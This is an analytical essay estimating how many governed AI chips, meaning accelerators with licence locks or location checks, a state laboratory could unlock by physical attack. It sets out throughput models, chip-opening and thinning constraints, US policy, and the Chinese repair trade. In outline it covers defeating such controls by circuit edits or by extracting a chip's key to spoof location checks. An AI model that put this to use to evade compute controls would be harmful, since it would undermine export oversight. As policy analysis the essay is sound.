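# How many governed AI chips could a state laboratory unlock by physical attack?

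## Governed chips and attacks that must be repeated on each one

AI accelerators are processors designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. A few firms design them, chiefly the American company Nvidia, and since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful ones to China. Some researchers and legislators want to go further and build controls into the chips to enforce the conditions of sale after delivery. A governed chip is an AI accelerator with such a control, which limits where, when or how its owner may use it.

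A state that holds governed chips could try to remove the control by opening each chip in a laboratory and altering or reading its circuits. The threat to the control depends largely on how fast the laboratory works, since freeing ten chips a week would be a nuisance but freeing ten thousand would make the control pointless. No public study has measured the rate for a current accelerator, so any estimate has to combine measurements on other kinds of chip with assumptions, and distinguish between the two.

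### A licence and a location check

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed control called offline licensing, in which a chip performs operations only while it has a valid licence. In a typical version, an authority issues the licence as a short digital message with a cryptographic signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The licence might permit a set number of operations or expire on a date. A circuit on the chip checks the signature, tracks how much of the licence is left, and halts the chip when the licence runs out. The scheme is "offline" because the owner can carry the message in by hand, so the chip needs no standing connection to the authority. The authority can stop the chip from running beyond its current licence by declining to issue another.

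The other example is a location check. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has. The server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer.

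A location check only produces a report, and somebody has to act on it. A regulator might stop further sales to the owner, or the result might be used to lock the chip. O'Gara and colleagues mention locking when they discuss deactivating chips that turn up in countries under export controls. The difference matters a lot to an attacker, because a chip that only reports its position keeps computing after the owner unplugs the network cable, while a chip that needs a licence stops when the licence expires.

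### The owner as attacker

A governed chip has to be secured against its own owner, whereas most computer security protects the owner from outsiders. The party that wants the control to work may be on another continent. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts the possible attackers into commercial firms, well-resourced groups outside government, and nation states. A firm has to worry about courts and future deliveries, but a state can ignore foreign courts, keep its own laboratories and accept the loss of any chips it ruins. It may also hold smuggled chips. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to US senators in December 2026 that smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China.

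An attacker who owns the chip can try more than a remote attacker, who can only send it data and hope for a flaw in how it responds. The owner can keep the chip off the network, so that no correction or revocation ever reaches it, and can work on it unobserved for months. The owner can also cut it open to attack the checking circuit, the stored keys and the counter. The manufacturer can only make these parts hard to reach, because it cannot take the chip back.

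Ansari therefore argues for hardware that shows signs of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors rely on, which is a more modest standard than a chip nobody can break into. This is sensible for a treaty whose members admit inspectors. It does less against a state that openly breaks the rules, because signs of tampering are useful only if someone inspects the chips.

There are three kinds of physical work. Decapsulation removes a chip's packaging to expose the silicon. A circuit edit changes the wiring or transistors of a finished chip, usually with a focused ion beam (FIB), an instrument that cuts or deposits material at nanometre scale. Probing measures signals or stored values inside the chip. An attacker might use editing to change how the chip behaves, for example to make it run without a licence, and probing to learn a secret, such as the key with which the chip signs its replies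 to a location check.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

Security evaluators, notably those who certify smart cards, divide the work of an attack into two parts. Identification is the one-time work of finding an attack that succeeds, and exploitation is the work of applying it to each further chip. In an invented example, a team spends a year and ruins forty chips learning which alteration defeats a control, then needs two days at the bench to make the same alteration to the next chip. The year of identification is the same whether the state owns ten chips or a million, but the two days of exploitation recur for every chip and determine the weekly output once the research is over.

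A class break is a single discovery that unlocks every chip of a type with little further work. If all chips of one model accept licences signed with the same secret key, a spy who copies that key from the licensing authority can issue licences for all of them, and unlocking each chip then only requires sending it a file. In a per-chip attack, the attacker must repeat the physical work on every chip. If the factory gives each chip its own random secret, and the attacker needs that secret, reading it out of one chip does not help with the next.

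Laboratory attacks do not always have to be repeated on each chip. If the designer stored one common secret in all the chips, a laboratory would need to open only one of them successfully. Opened chips can also expose internal software, and a flaw in that software may be usable against the whole fleet, meaning all the governed chips that the attacker holds and wants to unlock. A competent state would presumably use the first chips it sacrifices to look for such a shortcut, known as a class break. It would attack chips one at a time only if the search failed or while it continued. Any estimate of weekly output therefore applies only if no class break is found, and does not account for how likely one is.

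Opponents of the controls also worry about class breaks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that American and allied buyers would receive the same chips. An adversary who found a flaw in the control could use it to locate or even disable chips in government and military systems. The objection is strongest against a control that can switch a chip off remotely. It is much weaker against a licence check that takes no commands from outside, though a flaw in that check could still stop work by making a chip reject valid licences.

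### Why fleet size matters

A few unlocked chips would be of little use to a state that wants to train a large model. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that a leading developer typically uses more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a data-centre accelerator now commonly used as a unit for measuring computing capacity. Frontier clusters have grown since then, so the figure is best treated as a minimum.

A laboratory that unlocked 10 chips a week would need 10,000 weeks, or about 190 years, to unlock 100,000. At 100 a week, it would need about 19 years. To finish within a year, it would have to deliver about 1,900 working chips every week. These rates illustrate what scale would matter and are not estimates of what a laboratory can do.

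A slow attack that must be repeated on each chip becomes more useful as chips become more powerful, even if the laboratory gets no faster. Analysts often convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents, units of computing power equal to one H100, and a newer chip can count as several. If each governed chip were worth four H100s, 25,000 chips would match the computing power of 100,000 H100s, and a laboratory unlocking 100 chips a week would finish in just under five years.

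Delay helps the defender, though. A large training run needs its chips together, in one cluster or a few linked ones, so the first chips the laboratory unlocks must wait for the rest or do smaller jobs. Meanwhile, rivals with a lawful supply install better hardware, so a cluster that takes five years to unlock will be about five years out of date when it is finished.

The number of unlocked chips a state needs depends on how it plans to use them. A few dozen can run a finished model for a limited group of users, and a few thousand can train a respectable model, though one well behind the leaders. An intelligence agency that wanted to run a stolen model privately on its own premises might need only a very small laboratory. Having to repeat the attack on each chip protects against large-scale training but offers little protection against these smaller uses.

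### Which controls exist in December 2026

The measure closest to adoption is the Chip Security Act, a US bill aimed at smuggling. Its May 2025 text defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly, as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that the original Senate version would also have required a study of ways to modify what a chip can do, which is close to locking it.

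The later text is narrower. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered it in June 2026 as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require that advanced data-centre AI chips carry some means of verifying that nobody has diverted them to a forbidden destination. The duty would apply when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The text lists several acceptable means:

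- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic attestations by a reliable company, normally one with American headquarters, that it can account for every chip;
- location checks in which the chip exchanges messages with a trusted server, using secure software or firmware;
- other mechanisms that the Secretary finds convincing.

Two of the named options need no control on the chip. Under another clause, nothing in the act directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (a block on use outside a set area) or any other mechanism that may hinder a chip's function. The act also does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, and that an owner with notice can move chips before the inspectors arrive.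 Rehman disclaims any legal training, but the bill's wording supports this reading.

The Chip Security Act was not law as of 4 December 2026. A House committee had approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) listed three chip measures for possible inclusion in the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose consent the package needed, and cites a Bloomberg report that the final text could appear within days. Until it does, the evidence that the act will be included is reported agreement among congressional leaders, and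 the wording could still differ from the June version.

Without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips, to use its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It infers location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no starting date, and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to distinguish most countries but not neighbouring data centres.

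Earlier, in March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, but his account is easy to believe because a tool already covers 100,000 chips.

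Locks on the chip are much further off. Ansari rates the readiness of 20 proposed mechanisms. On-chip metering, which would count operations for a use-based licence, is among those that still require research and have no working prototype. So is James Petrie's proposal to scatter thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each of which would stop part of the chip without a valid licence. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that the mechanisms would take another 4 years to spread widely. If a firm started in December 2026, widespread use would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

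The controls closest to adoption leave a physical attacker little to unlock. Under the June text of the Chip Security Act, a smuggled chip might fail its location check, and the exporter might have to report the failure, but the chip could still train models. A state would need a laboratory only if it wanted to hide the diversion, for instance by extracting the chip's key so that a machine at the approved address could respond to the check in its place. Large-scale unlocking would matter only for chips that the controls can stop from working.

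The June text could lead to such chips. Its clause on kill switches contains no instruction to require them, but it does not forbid them. Two years after enactment, and annually for three years after that, the Secretary would have to assess stronger mechanisms, including methods to prevent tampering, and could then make them compulsory. Each assessment would have to include an estimate of the cost of tampering with the chips, disabling them or getting round their protections "at-scale". If the act becomes law around the end of 2026, the first estimate would be due around the end of 2028.

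## Calculating a laboratory's weekly output

Ansari accepts that a state's failure-analysis laboratory could edit or probe governed chips, but argues that such attacks "do not scale" because working on thousands of chips one at a time would be too expensive even for a highly capable state. Ansari gives no calculation. A simple one treats the laboratory as a production line in which each chip passes through several stages of work and comes out either unlocked or ruined.

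### The formula

Each chip that enters the line is a chip start. It takes up time on instruments such as FIBs, and it takes up the time of the specialists who prepare the chip, run the instruments and check the result. Cachon and Terwiesch (2023), in *Operations Management*, a business-school textbook, calculate the capacity of a resource by dividing the number of workers or machines by the time that each needs per unit. The whole process can go no faster than the resource with the smallest capacity, which they call the bottleneck. It is the binding constraint, the one limit whose relaxation would raise the total. A laboratory that destroys some of its chips also has to multiply by the share that survive:

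T = Y × min(C₁, C₂, …)

Cᵢ = Hᵢ ÷ hᵢ

Y = s₁ × s₂ × s₃

- T is throughput, the number of unlocked, working chips delivered per week.
- Y is yield, the share of chip starts that end as unlocked chips fit for normal use.
- Cᵢ is the capacity of resource i (the instruments, say, or the specialists), in chip starts per week.
- Hᵢ is the number of hours per week for which resource i is available, added up over all its machines or people.
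- hᵢ is the number of hours of resource i that an average chip start uses.
- s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the survival rates at three stages: opening the chip, editing or probing it, and returning it to service.

*Yield Modeling and Analysis* (Leachman 2014), a set of lecture notes on chip factories, derives a product of this form by assuming that defects from different steps occur independently. The assumption is unnecessary if each survival rate is measured only on chips that have come through the earlier stages, including any that were damaged there. It matters when an analyst takes the rates from separate experiments. A chip slightly damaged during opening may be more likely to fail during editing than the fresh chips used in a published test, in which case the product would be too high.

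The formula also assumes that the laboratory always has chips available to attack. If smugglers deliver only 100 a week, the laboratory can start work on only 100 a week, even if it has capacity for more.

### A base case, with every input assumed

The numbers below are all assumptions, used to illustrate the formula. Edit times and success rates measured on other kinds of chip can later replace some of them.

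The laboratory has 20 instruments. Each is usable for 84 hours a week, and the other half of the week goes to maintenance, calibration and repairs. An average start needs 4 instrument hours, so the instruments allow 20 × 84 ÷ 4 = 420 starts a week. The laboratory also has 60 specialists, each with 30 productive hours a week. An average start needs 8 specialist hours, so staff limit the laboratory to 60 × 30 ÷ 8 = 225 starts a week.

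Of the chips started, 90% survive opening, 80% of those survive editing or probing, and 95% of those return to service. The yield is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.684, and the throughput is

T = 0.684 × min(420, 225) = 0.684 × 225 ≈ 154 working chips a week.

The other 71 chips are scrap. In 52 weeks the laboratory delivers about 8,000 working chips and destroys about 3,700. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The laboratory would reach 10,000 after about 65 weeks.

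If these assumptions are right, one laboratory could unlock thousands of chips a year, and Ansari's objection would have to be about the expense. But the result depends heavily on the assumption of 8 specialist hours per start. If each start took 80 hours, the laboratory would unlock about 15 chips a week, or 800 a year, and Ansari's objection would hold for thousands of chips, at least for a laboratory of this size.

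The 8 hours is an average over all starts, including those that fail. Project Production Institute's *Little's Law in Production Systems with Yield Loss* describes a line in which each step passes on only a fraction of its units, so units lost early take up no time at later steps. Suppose opening a chip takes 2 specialist hours, editing or probing it takes 4, and returning it to service takes 3 hours 20 minutes, with failures occurring at the end of a stage. A chip that survives needs 9 hours 20 minutes. Only 90% of starts reach editing or probing and only 72% reach the last stage, so the average start needs 2 + 0.90 × 4 + 0.72 × 3⅓ = 8 hours. Timing only the successful chips would therefore overstate the hours per start.

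### Why more instruments would not help

In the base case, the instruments are busy for 900 of their 1,680 usable hours. Eleven instruments would be enough, since they could handle 11 × 84 ÷ 4 = 231 starts and the staff can handle only 225. Buying another twenty would raise the instruments' capacity from 420 starts to 840, but the staff limit would keep the laboratory's output at 154 chips.

eCampusOntario's *The Bottleneck Phenomenon and Its Impact on Process Capacity* (2024) works through the same mistake in a workshop that makes tote bags. Cutting, stitching, adding zips and packing take 4, 7, 10 and 5 minutes a bag, so in a seven-hour day the person adding zips limits the workshop to 42 bags. A $3,500 machine that speeds up stitching would add nothing. A second person on zips would raise output to 60 bags, where stitching becomes the new bottleneck.

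Each extra specialist the laboratory hires adds 3.75 starts a week, or about 2.6 working chips, until there are 112 specialists. At that point staff and instruments both allow 420 starts a week, the laboratory delivers 287 chips a week, and further hiring adds no output without more instruments. An outside analyst who estimated output from the number of FIBs, because they are easier to count than people, would overstate the laboratory's output before any new hiring by almost 90%.

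These calculations assume that any of the 60 specialists can do any job, which may not be true. Cachon and Terwiesch describe a sandwich shop with three employees that can serve 90 customers an hour when each employee makes whole sandwiches. When each does one step instead, and the steps take 37, 46 and 37 seconds, the shop can serve only about 78, because the slowest step limits output. With the stage times assumed above, a laboratory that assigned 20 specialists to each stage would be limited by editing to about 167 starts, and would deliver 114 working chips instead of 154. Dividing the specialists 15, 27 and 18 would restore the full 225 starts. A state would soon notice the imbalance, but retraining someone who repackages chips to operate a FIB could take a long time.

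### Halving and doubling each input

The table shows the weekly number of working chips when one input changes and the others stay at their base values. A survival rate cannot exceed 100%, so the table halves and doubles the share of chips lost at each of the three stages.

| Input | Base value | Chips per week if halved | Chips per week if doubled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Instruments | 20 | 144 | 154 |
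| Usable hours per instrument | 84 | 144 | 154 |
| Instrument hours per start | 4 | 154 | 144 |
| Specialists | 60 | 77 | 287 |
| Productive hours per specialist | 30 | 77 | 287 |
| Specialist hours per start | 8 | 287 | 77 |
| Share lost in opening | 10% | 162 | 137 |
| Share lost in editing or probing | 20% | 173 | 115 |
| Share lost in return to service | 5% | 158 | 146 |

The instrument inputs hardly matter here. Even half the instruments would allow 210 starts, only slightly fewer than the staff can manage. The three staff inputs matter a great deal, and a mistake of a factor of two in any of them moves the answer to 77 or 287. (Two of the doublings are unrealistic, since an instrument would have to run without a break and a specialist would have to put in 60 productive hours.)

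Errors in the staff inputs also have uneven effects. If all three inputs were worse by a factor of two (30 specialists, 15 productive hours and 16 hours per start), output would fall to about 19 chips a week. If all three were better by a factor of two, the instruments would limit output to 287 chips a week. One unfavorable input is therefore enough to produce a low estimate, while a high estimate requires every input to be favorable.

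Halving a survival rate, rather than doubling a loss, would cut output to 77 chips a week if the hours per start stayed the same. But if only 45% of chips survived opening, fewer would go on to the later stages, and with the stage times above, the average start would take 5 specialist hours instead of 8. The staff could then start 360 chips a week and deliver about 123. That is more than the simple formula indicates, but the laboratory would destroy 237 chips a week.

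Ruined chips reduce the laboratory's weekly output and limit how many chips it can ever unlock. Bohn and Terwiesch (1999) argue in *The Economics of Yield-Driven Processes* that yield is especially important when capacity is scarce, and calculate from examples in hard-disk manufacturing that three percentage points of yield can be worth about 6% of gross revenue. This calculation assumes that the laboratory is short of capacity. It spends 8 specialist hours per start but 11.7 per working chip, because the hours spent on ruined chips produce nothing. At a yield of 0.684, the state can unlock at most 6,840 chips from a fleet of 10,000 governed chips, however long it waits.

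### Ramp-up and the cost of haste

The formula describes a laboratory with an established routine. Terwiesch and Xu (2004) define production ramp-up as the period when a facility scales a new process from small laboratory batches to the volumes needed to meet demand, and they report substantial yield losses during this period. A state would have to scale up in the same way when it moved from identification to exploitation at 225 starts a week. If output rose linearly from zero to 154 chips a week over the first six months, the laboratory would end the first year with about 6,000 working chips instead of 8,000.

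Research would also compete with production. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* models learning as deliberate experiments that use capacity now to improve yields later. The base case has plenty of idle instruments for experiments, but every specialist who runs one leaves production. If ten of the sixty specialists kept looking for a class break, weekly output would fall from 154 to 128 chips, which a state might well think worthwhile.

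*Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* also examines a trade-off in which faster production causes more defects. Hours per start and survival rates are separate inputs in the formula, but an attacker who rushes could find that cutting the hours also lowers survival. Suppose managers cut specialist time from 8 hours per start to 6, and survival in editing drops from 80% to 60%. Starts rise to 300 a week and yield falls to 0.513, so the laboratory still delivers 154 working chips a week but destroys 146 instead of 71.

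### Learning curves

Practice would push in the other direction. A learning curve describes how the time or cost of a job falls as experience accumulates. In the usual form, which Cachon and Terwiesch set out, each doubling of cumulative output reduces the cost of a unit by the same percentage. Applied to specialist hours, this gives

h(N) = h(N₀) × L^k, where k = log₂(N ÷ N₀).

Here h(N) is the time the Nth chip takes, N₀ is the number of a chip whose time is known, k is the number of doublings from N₀ to N, and L is the learning rate. If L is 0.9, every doubling cuts the time by 10%.

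Suppose that the laboratory needs 8 specialist hours for its 1,000th chip and that L is 0.9. By the 8,000th start, three doublings later, the time per chip would be 8 × 0.9³ = 5.8 hours, and weekly output would be about 211 working chips. Further gains would come slowly, because each doubling takes twice as many chips as the one before. After six doublings, at 64,000 starts, the instruments would limit output instead of the specialists, and it would level off at 287 chips a week. Reaching that point would take more than three years at these rates. Losing fewer chips could raise output further, by at most 46% above its level at a yield of 0.684.

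The 0.9 is another assumption, and even a learning rate measured in another industry would be a weak guide. Cachon and Terwiesch warn that learning curves are an empirical regularity and "not a law of nature", and that rates differ between companies because some manage learning better than others. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the improvement in chip factories to deliberate efforts to raise yields, where most earlier studies had treated it as a by-product of volume. A laboratory that only repeated the same edit thousands of times might therefore improve little. The study also finds that some knowledge is lost when a new process is moved from the place where it was developed, so a second laboratory built to the same plan would probably start out slower than the first.

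How quickly the laboratory could reduce its losses also depends on their cause. Leachman separates random defects from systematic losses, which leave a recognisable pattern, such as a run of bad units from a badly adjusted machine. Factories can usually reduce systematic losses faster because the pattern helps them find the cause. The laboratory might correct the problem within weeks if one faulty setting caused most of the 20% lost in editing, but progress would be much slower if the chips failed from scattered accidents at the limit of the instrument's precision.

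### Queues and breakdowns

Processing times vary from chip to chip. If one chip takes three hours and the next takes fifteen, a queue forms behind the slow one. The queue delays the chips in it but does not by itself reduce weekly output, provided the bottleneck always has chips to work on. If every chip spent two weeks in the laboratory, about 450 would be in process at any time, and the first unlocked chips would appear two weeks after work began. That delay is minor over a 65-week campaign.

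Output falls when an uneven flow of chips leaves the bottleneck idle. *LineFlow* (2025), a study of production-line control, describes how trouble at one station spreads to the stations before and after it, how parts waiting between stations reduce the effect, and how the bottleneck can move while the line is running. A laboratory could keep a tray of opened chips ready for the editing stage so that editing could continue through a bad day at the opening stage.

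Some bottlenecks do not show up in a count of hours. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) ranks the steps of a chip-making process by how badly they hold up work. One of the ten worst steps had the highest score for load, the kind of bottleneck that the formula captures. Another scored zero for both load and queues, but was among the ten because its processing times were unpredictable and much of its work had to be redone. The final test of an unlocked chip could be a similar bottleneck if chips often had to go back for a second edit. An analyst can allow for the repeat work by raising the hours per start, but only after learning how often it happens.

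Breakdowns would have little effect on output in the base case. The 84 usable hours already allow for average repair time, and nine instruments could be out of action at once without reducing output, provided the instruments are interchangeable. If every chip had to pass through a single rare machine, that machine would need its own term in the formula, and a month's wait for a spare part could stop output for a month. The laboratory would have no spare specialists, so six off sick would reduce output by about 15 working chips a week.

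### Chips that fail later

Throughput counts the chips that work on the day they leave the laboratory. Some may fail weeks later, because heat and constant use can break a connection that was weakened by opening or editing the chip, and no short test would find all of them.

If 1% of the unlocked chips still in service failed each week, the state would have about 6,300 working chips after a year instead of 8,000. The stock would keep growing, but more and more slowly, because weekly failures would rise with it. It would level off at about 15,400 chips, when weekly failures would equal the 154 newly unlocked chips. At a failure rate of 0.1% a week, it would level off at about 154,000.

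## Opening an accelerator and returning it to service

The base case assumed 2 specialist hours to open a chip, with 90% surviving, and 3 hours 20 minutes to return an edited chip to service, with 95% surviving. Figures from failure analysis and server repair apply only roughly to an unlocked accelerator. Failure-analysis laboratories routinely open chips to find out why they broke but seldom need them to run for months afterwards, while repair shops routinely put chips back into working servers but seldom need to expose the silicon.

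### From the server to bare silicon

An H100 for large servers comes as a module, a small circuit board that carries the chip's package and sits under a heavy cooler. Lenovo allows only technicians it has certified to remove the module, according to its service page *SXM5 GPU replacement (trained technician only)*. After removing the module, the laboratory takes off the cooler and may also have to unsolder the package from the board, if the enclosure does not react to being opened.

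Decapsulation in the narrow sense, exposing the silicon, is quick. In *Measurement and Simulation of the Magnetic Fields from a 555 Timer* (2021), researchers exposed the silicon of a cheap timer chip with less than a minute of etching, and the chip still worked. Other packages lose their electrical contacts when a laboratory opens them from behind. *Flip-Chip and Backside Techniques* (2019), a tutorial for failure analysts, shows how the laboratory then has to put what remains into a new package and reconnect it. Accelerators avoid this problem because manufacturers mount their silicon face down (flip chip), with the contacts underneath and the plain back facing the cooler.

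Thinning is the slow part. Roughly three-quarters of a millimetre of plain silicon covers the transistors, and laboratories usually grind and polish most of it away before they use a FIB. *Processes for Thinning and Polishing Highly Warped Die* (Martin, 2022) describes this work on large dies (a die is the piece of silicon inside a package). Most samples can still run when thinned to 50 microns (a twentieth of a millimetre). A good operator needs five to six hours for a die 18 millimetres square, and can do other work while the machine polishes. Martin's company builds such machines, so the figure probably reflects good equipment and a practised operator.

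The H100's main die covers about 814 square millimetres, two and a half times the area of Martin's example. If thinning time rose in proportion to area, it would take 13 to 15 hours. Mounting, cleaning and measuring should take about as long on a large die as on a small one, so 6 to 15 hours is a reasonable range. At 225 starts a week and 84 usable hours per machine, the laboratory would need between 17 and 41 polishing machines. The base case left these machines out, but a state could buy them. Specialist hours matter more, and the assumed 2 hours per chip is plausible only if the machines run mostly unattended.

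*Backside Circuit Edit on Full-Thickness Silicon Devices* (Scrudato, Herschbein and Rue, 2008) describes thinning as a significant barrier for some laboratories, because it takes specific hardware and considerable expertise. The paper examines editing chips without thinning them first. That would leave the die strong, but the FIB would have to remove much more silicon, so the laboratory would probably save polishing time but need more time on its most expensive instruments.

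Sources report losses less precisely than hours. Specialists regard polishing as a high-yield process while 50 to 100 microns of silicon remain, but "high yield" could mean 90% or 99%. Martin (2024) explains that a failure-analysis sample is usually one of a kind, so the laboratory develops its process on practice samples and then repeats it exactly. A state would have the advantage of repeating one process on thousands of identical chips, but practice would use up some of those chips. It would also be in more of a hurry, and faster grinding applies more force and breaks more dies. The 90% survival rate therefore remains an assumption.

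### A large die beside stacked memory

A die's size affects its risk of fracture as well as its polishing time. The die and the base beneath it expand at different rates, so the die bends as they cool after the manufacturer joins them hot. Martin (2023) explains that thinning does not reduce the force that bends the die, but leaves less silicon to bear it. At some thickness the die fractures, perhaps when the operator removes it from the holder. Martin estimates that a die thinned to 50 microns should survive handling and a test socket, but a year in a data centre is much harder to survive.

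Laboratories have gone much thinner on smaller dies. In *Adaptive Grinding and Polishing of Silicon Integrated Circuits to Ultra-Thin Remaining Thickness*, Chivas, DiBattista and Silverman (2015) thinned a 121-square-millimetre die in a test package to 3 microns, and a 109-square-millimetre die from a working type of chip to 5 microns. An H100 die is about seven times as large. Other analysts have thinned a 22 by 24 millimetre die to between 1 and 2 microns, but they were taking the chip apart layer by layer, so it didn't have to run again.

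The H100's package also holds several stacks of memory chips, which sit right beside the main die on a shared slice of silicon. Polishing tools leave uneven thickness near the edges of even an ordinary die, and on the H100 a tool that strays past the edge could hit a memory stack. Nvidia's newer Blackwell accelerators are harder still to open because they join two very large dies in one package.

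Practitioners confirm that such packages are difficult. Kottur, Takia and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Analysis in Transition*, surveyed about a hundred people in the industry, 69% of whom work on products that combine or stack several dies. Sample preparation was one of the most serious bottlenecks, and the listed concerns included large or warped packages. Several respondents wrote that traditional failure analysis is becoming too slow and too costly. Much of their worry is about destroying the evidence of a defect, which would not matter to a state that only wants the chip to work. But according to the survey, opening a package can also redistribute the stress inside it, which would matter a great deal for a chip that must then run for months.

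### Getting the heat out

The server version of the H100 can draw up to 700 watts, nearly a watt for every square millimetre of the main die. A thinned die spreads heat sideways from its busiest circuits less well than a thick one, so its hot spots get hotter. Martin wrote in a 2022 article that if the whole die is thinned to between 1 and 10 microns, heat can make it impossible to power the chip at all. Martin recommends leaving most of the die at 50 microns and thinning further only over the small area of interest.

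In *Global Die Ultra-Thin Silicon for Backside Diagnostics and Circuit Edit* (2009), O'Donnell and Scott of Intel were more optimistic. They described thinning an entire die to a uniform 10 microns and said they had resolved earlier concerns about heat and mechanical instability. They thinned chips for diagnosis and editing, for which a chip can run briefly, at reduced speed and under special cooling. Even the timer chip, which produces very little heat, stopped working when thinned below 20 to 30 microns.

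An unlocked accelerator has to run at full power in an ordinary server. The standard cooler presses on the main die and the memory stacks together, so if the laboratory has thinned the die alone by about 0.7 millimetres, the cooler no longer touches the die properly. The laboratory would have to adapt the cooling for every chip and check that it works. It could also run the chips at lower power, which would reduce the risk of overheating but yield less computing power from each chip.

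### Reassembly and testing

If the laboratory unsoldered the package, it has to solder it back on. That usually involves reballing, or replacing the small balls of solder that connect the package to its board. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) visits a man in China who considers unsoldering and reballing a graphics processor routine. The work can still go wrong, as in Tom's Hardware's *Dead RTX 5090 with a cracked PCB gets urgent surgery*, where an experienced repairer had to replace the same memory chip twice.

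That repairer could replace the memory because a gaming card's memory chips are mounted separately on the board. An H100's memory stacks are part of the package, and replacing one would be much finer work. Each round of soldering heats the stacks as well as the thinned die, so a chip that survives the edit can still fail if the heat damages its memory.

The tests that follow take hours. *고장 난 GPU, AI가 먼저 원인 찾는다⋯구글, 서버 수리시간 18% 단축* (최, 2026), a Korean news report, describes how Google uses AI to find the faulty part in a broken server. An AI server has more than 100 replaceable parts, and a technician who replaces the wrong one has to repeat several hours of tests. In a trial that included 225 repairs of H100 machines, the system cut average repair time by 18.3% compared with Google's older, rule-based diagnosis. A state laboratory would have a similar problem whenever a treated chip failed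 its tests, since the fault might be in the edit, the solder, the memory or the server.

The table shows how harsher values for opening and return would change the base case, with the other stage times as before.

| Change to the base case | Origin of the new value | Working chips per week |
|---|---|---:|
| None | Assumed | 154 |
| Opening takes 6 specialist hours instead of 2 | Borrowed: Martin's time for a smaller die, with the operator present throughout | 103 |
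| Opening takes 15 specialist hours | Borrowed: the same time scaled up by area | 59 |
| 70% survive opening instead of 90% | Assumed | 144 |
| 80% return to service instead of 95% | Assumed | 130 |
| 15 hours, 70% and 80% together | Mixed | 41 |

Difficulties in opening and reassembly could cut output to about a quarter, but even the worst combination leaves the laboratory with about 2,100 working chips a year. If the editing stage performs as assumed, these difficulties alone would not make the attack impractical.

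### China's repair trade

The best evidence on handling and testing at scale comes from Chinese firms that repair banned Nvidia accelerators, which Nvidia cannot legally repair in China. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg in July 2025, describes two such firms in Shenzhen. They said that about a dozen companies offered these repairs. The two firms worked mostly on H100s and the older A100s. One repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and charged $1,400 to $2,800 for each. The other could repair up to 200 a month and charged about 10% of a chip's original price.

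Those rates equal about 115 and 46 chips a week, so the two small firms could together handle about 161, nearly the 162 that reach the return-to-service stage each week in the base case. The larger firm's co-owner began working on AI chips only in late 2024, so a business experienced with gaming cards reached its rate in well under a year.

The larger firm also has a test room with space for 256 servers, where it imitates its customers' data centres. If each server held eight accelerators, a common arrangement, the room would hold 2,048 chips. A laboratory that sent 162 chips a week to such a room could keep each one under load for more than twelve weeks. Even with only one chip per server, it could test each chip for eleven days. Testing space is therefore unlikely to limit how many chips the laboratory could return to service.

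These figures come from anonymous owners describing their own businesses, and "up to" suggests a peak rather than an average. A repair may also be as simple as replacing a fan. Nobody has counted the repairs across the whole trade, but TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* extrapolates a total by treating the dozen firms as similar. Twelve firms at 500 a month would repair 72,000 chips a year. If the ten unnamed firms were each the size of the smaller named one, the total would be about 32,000.

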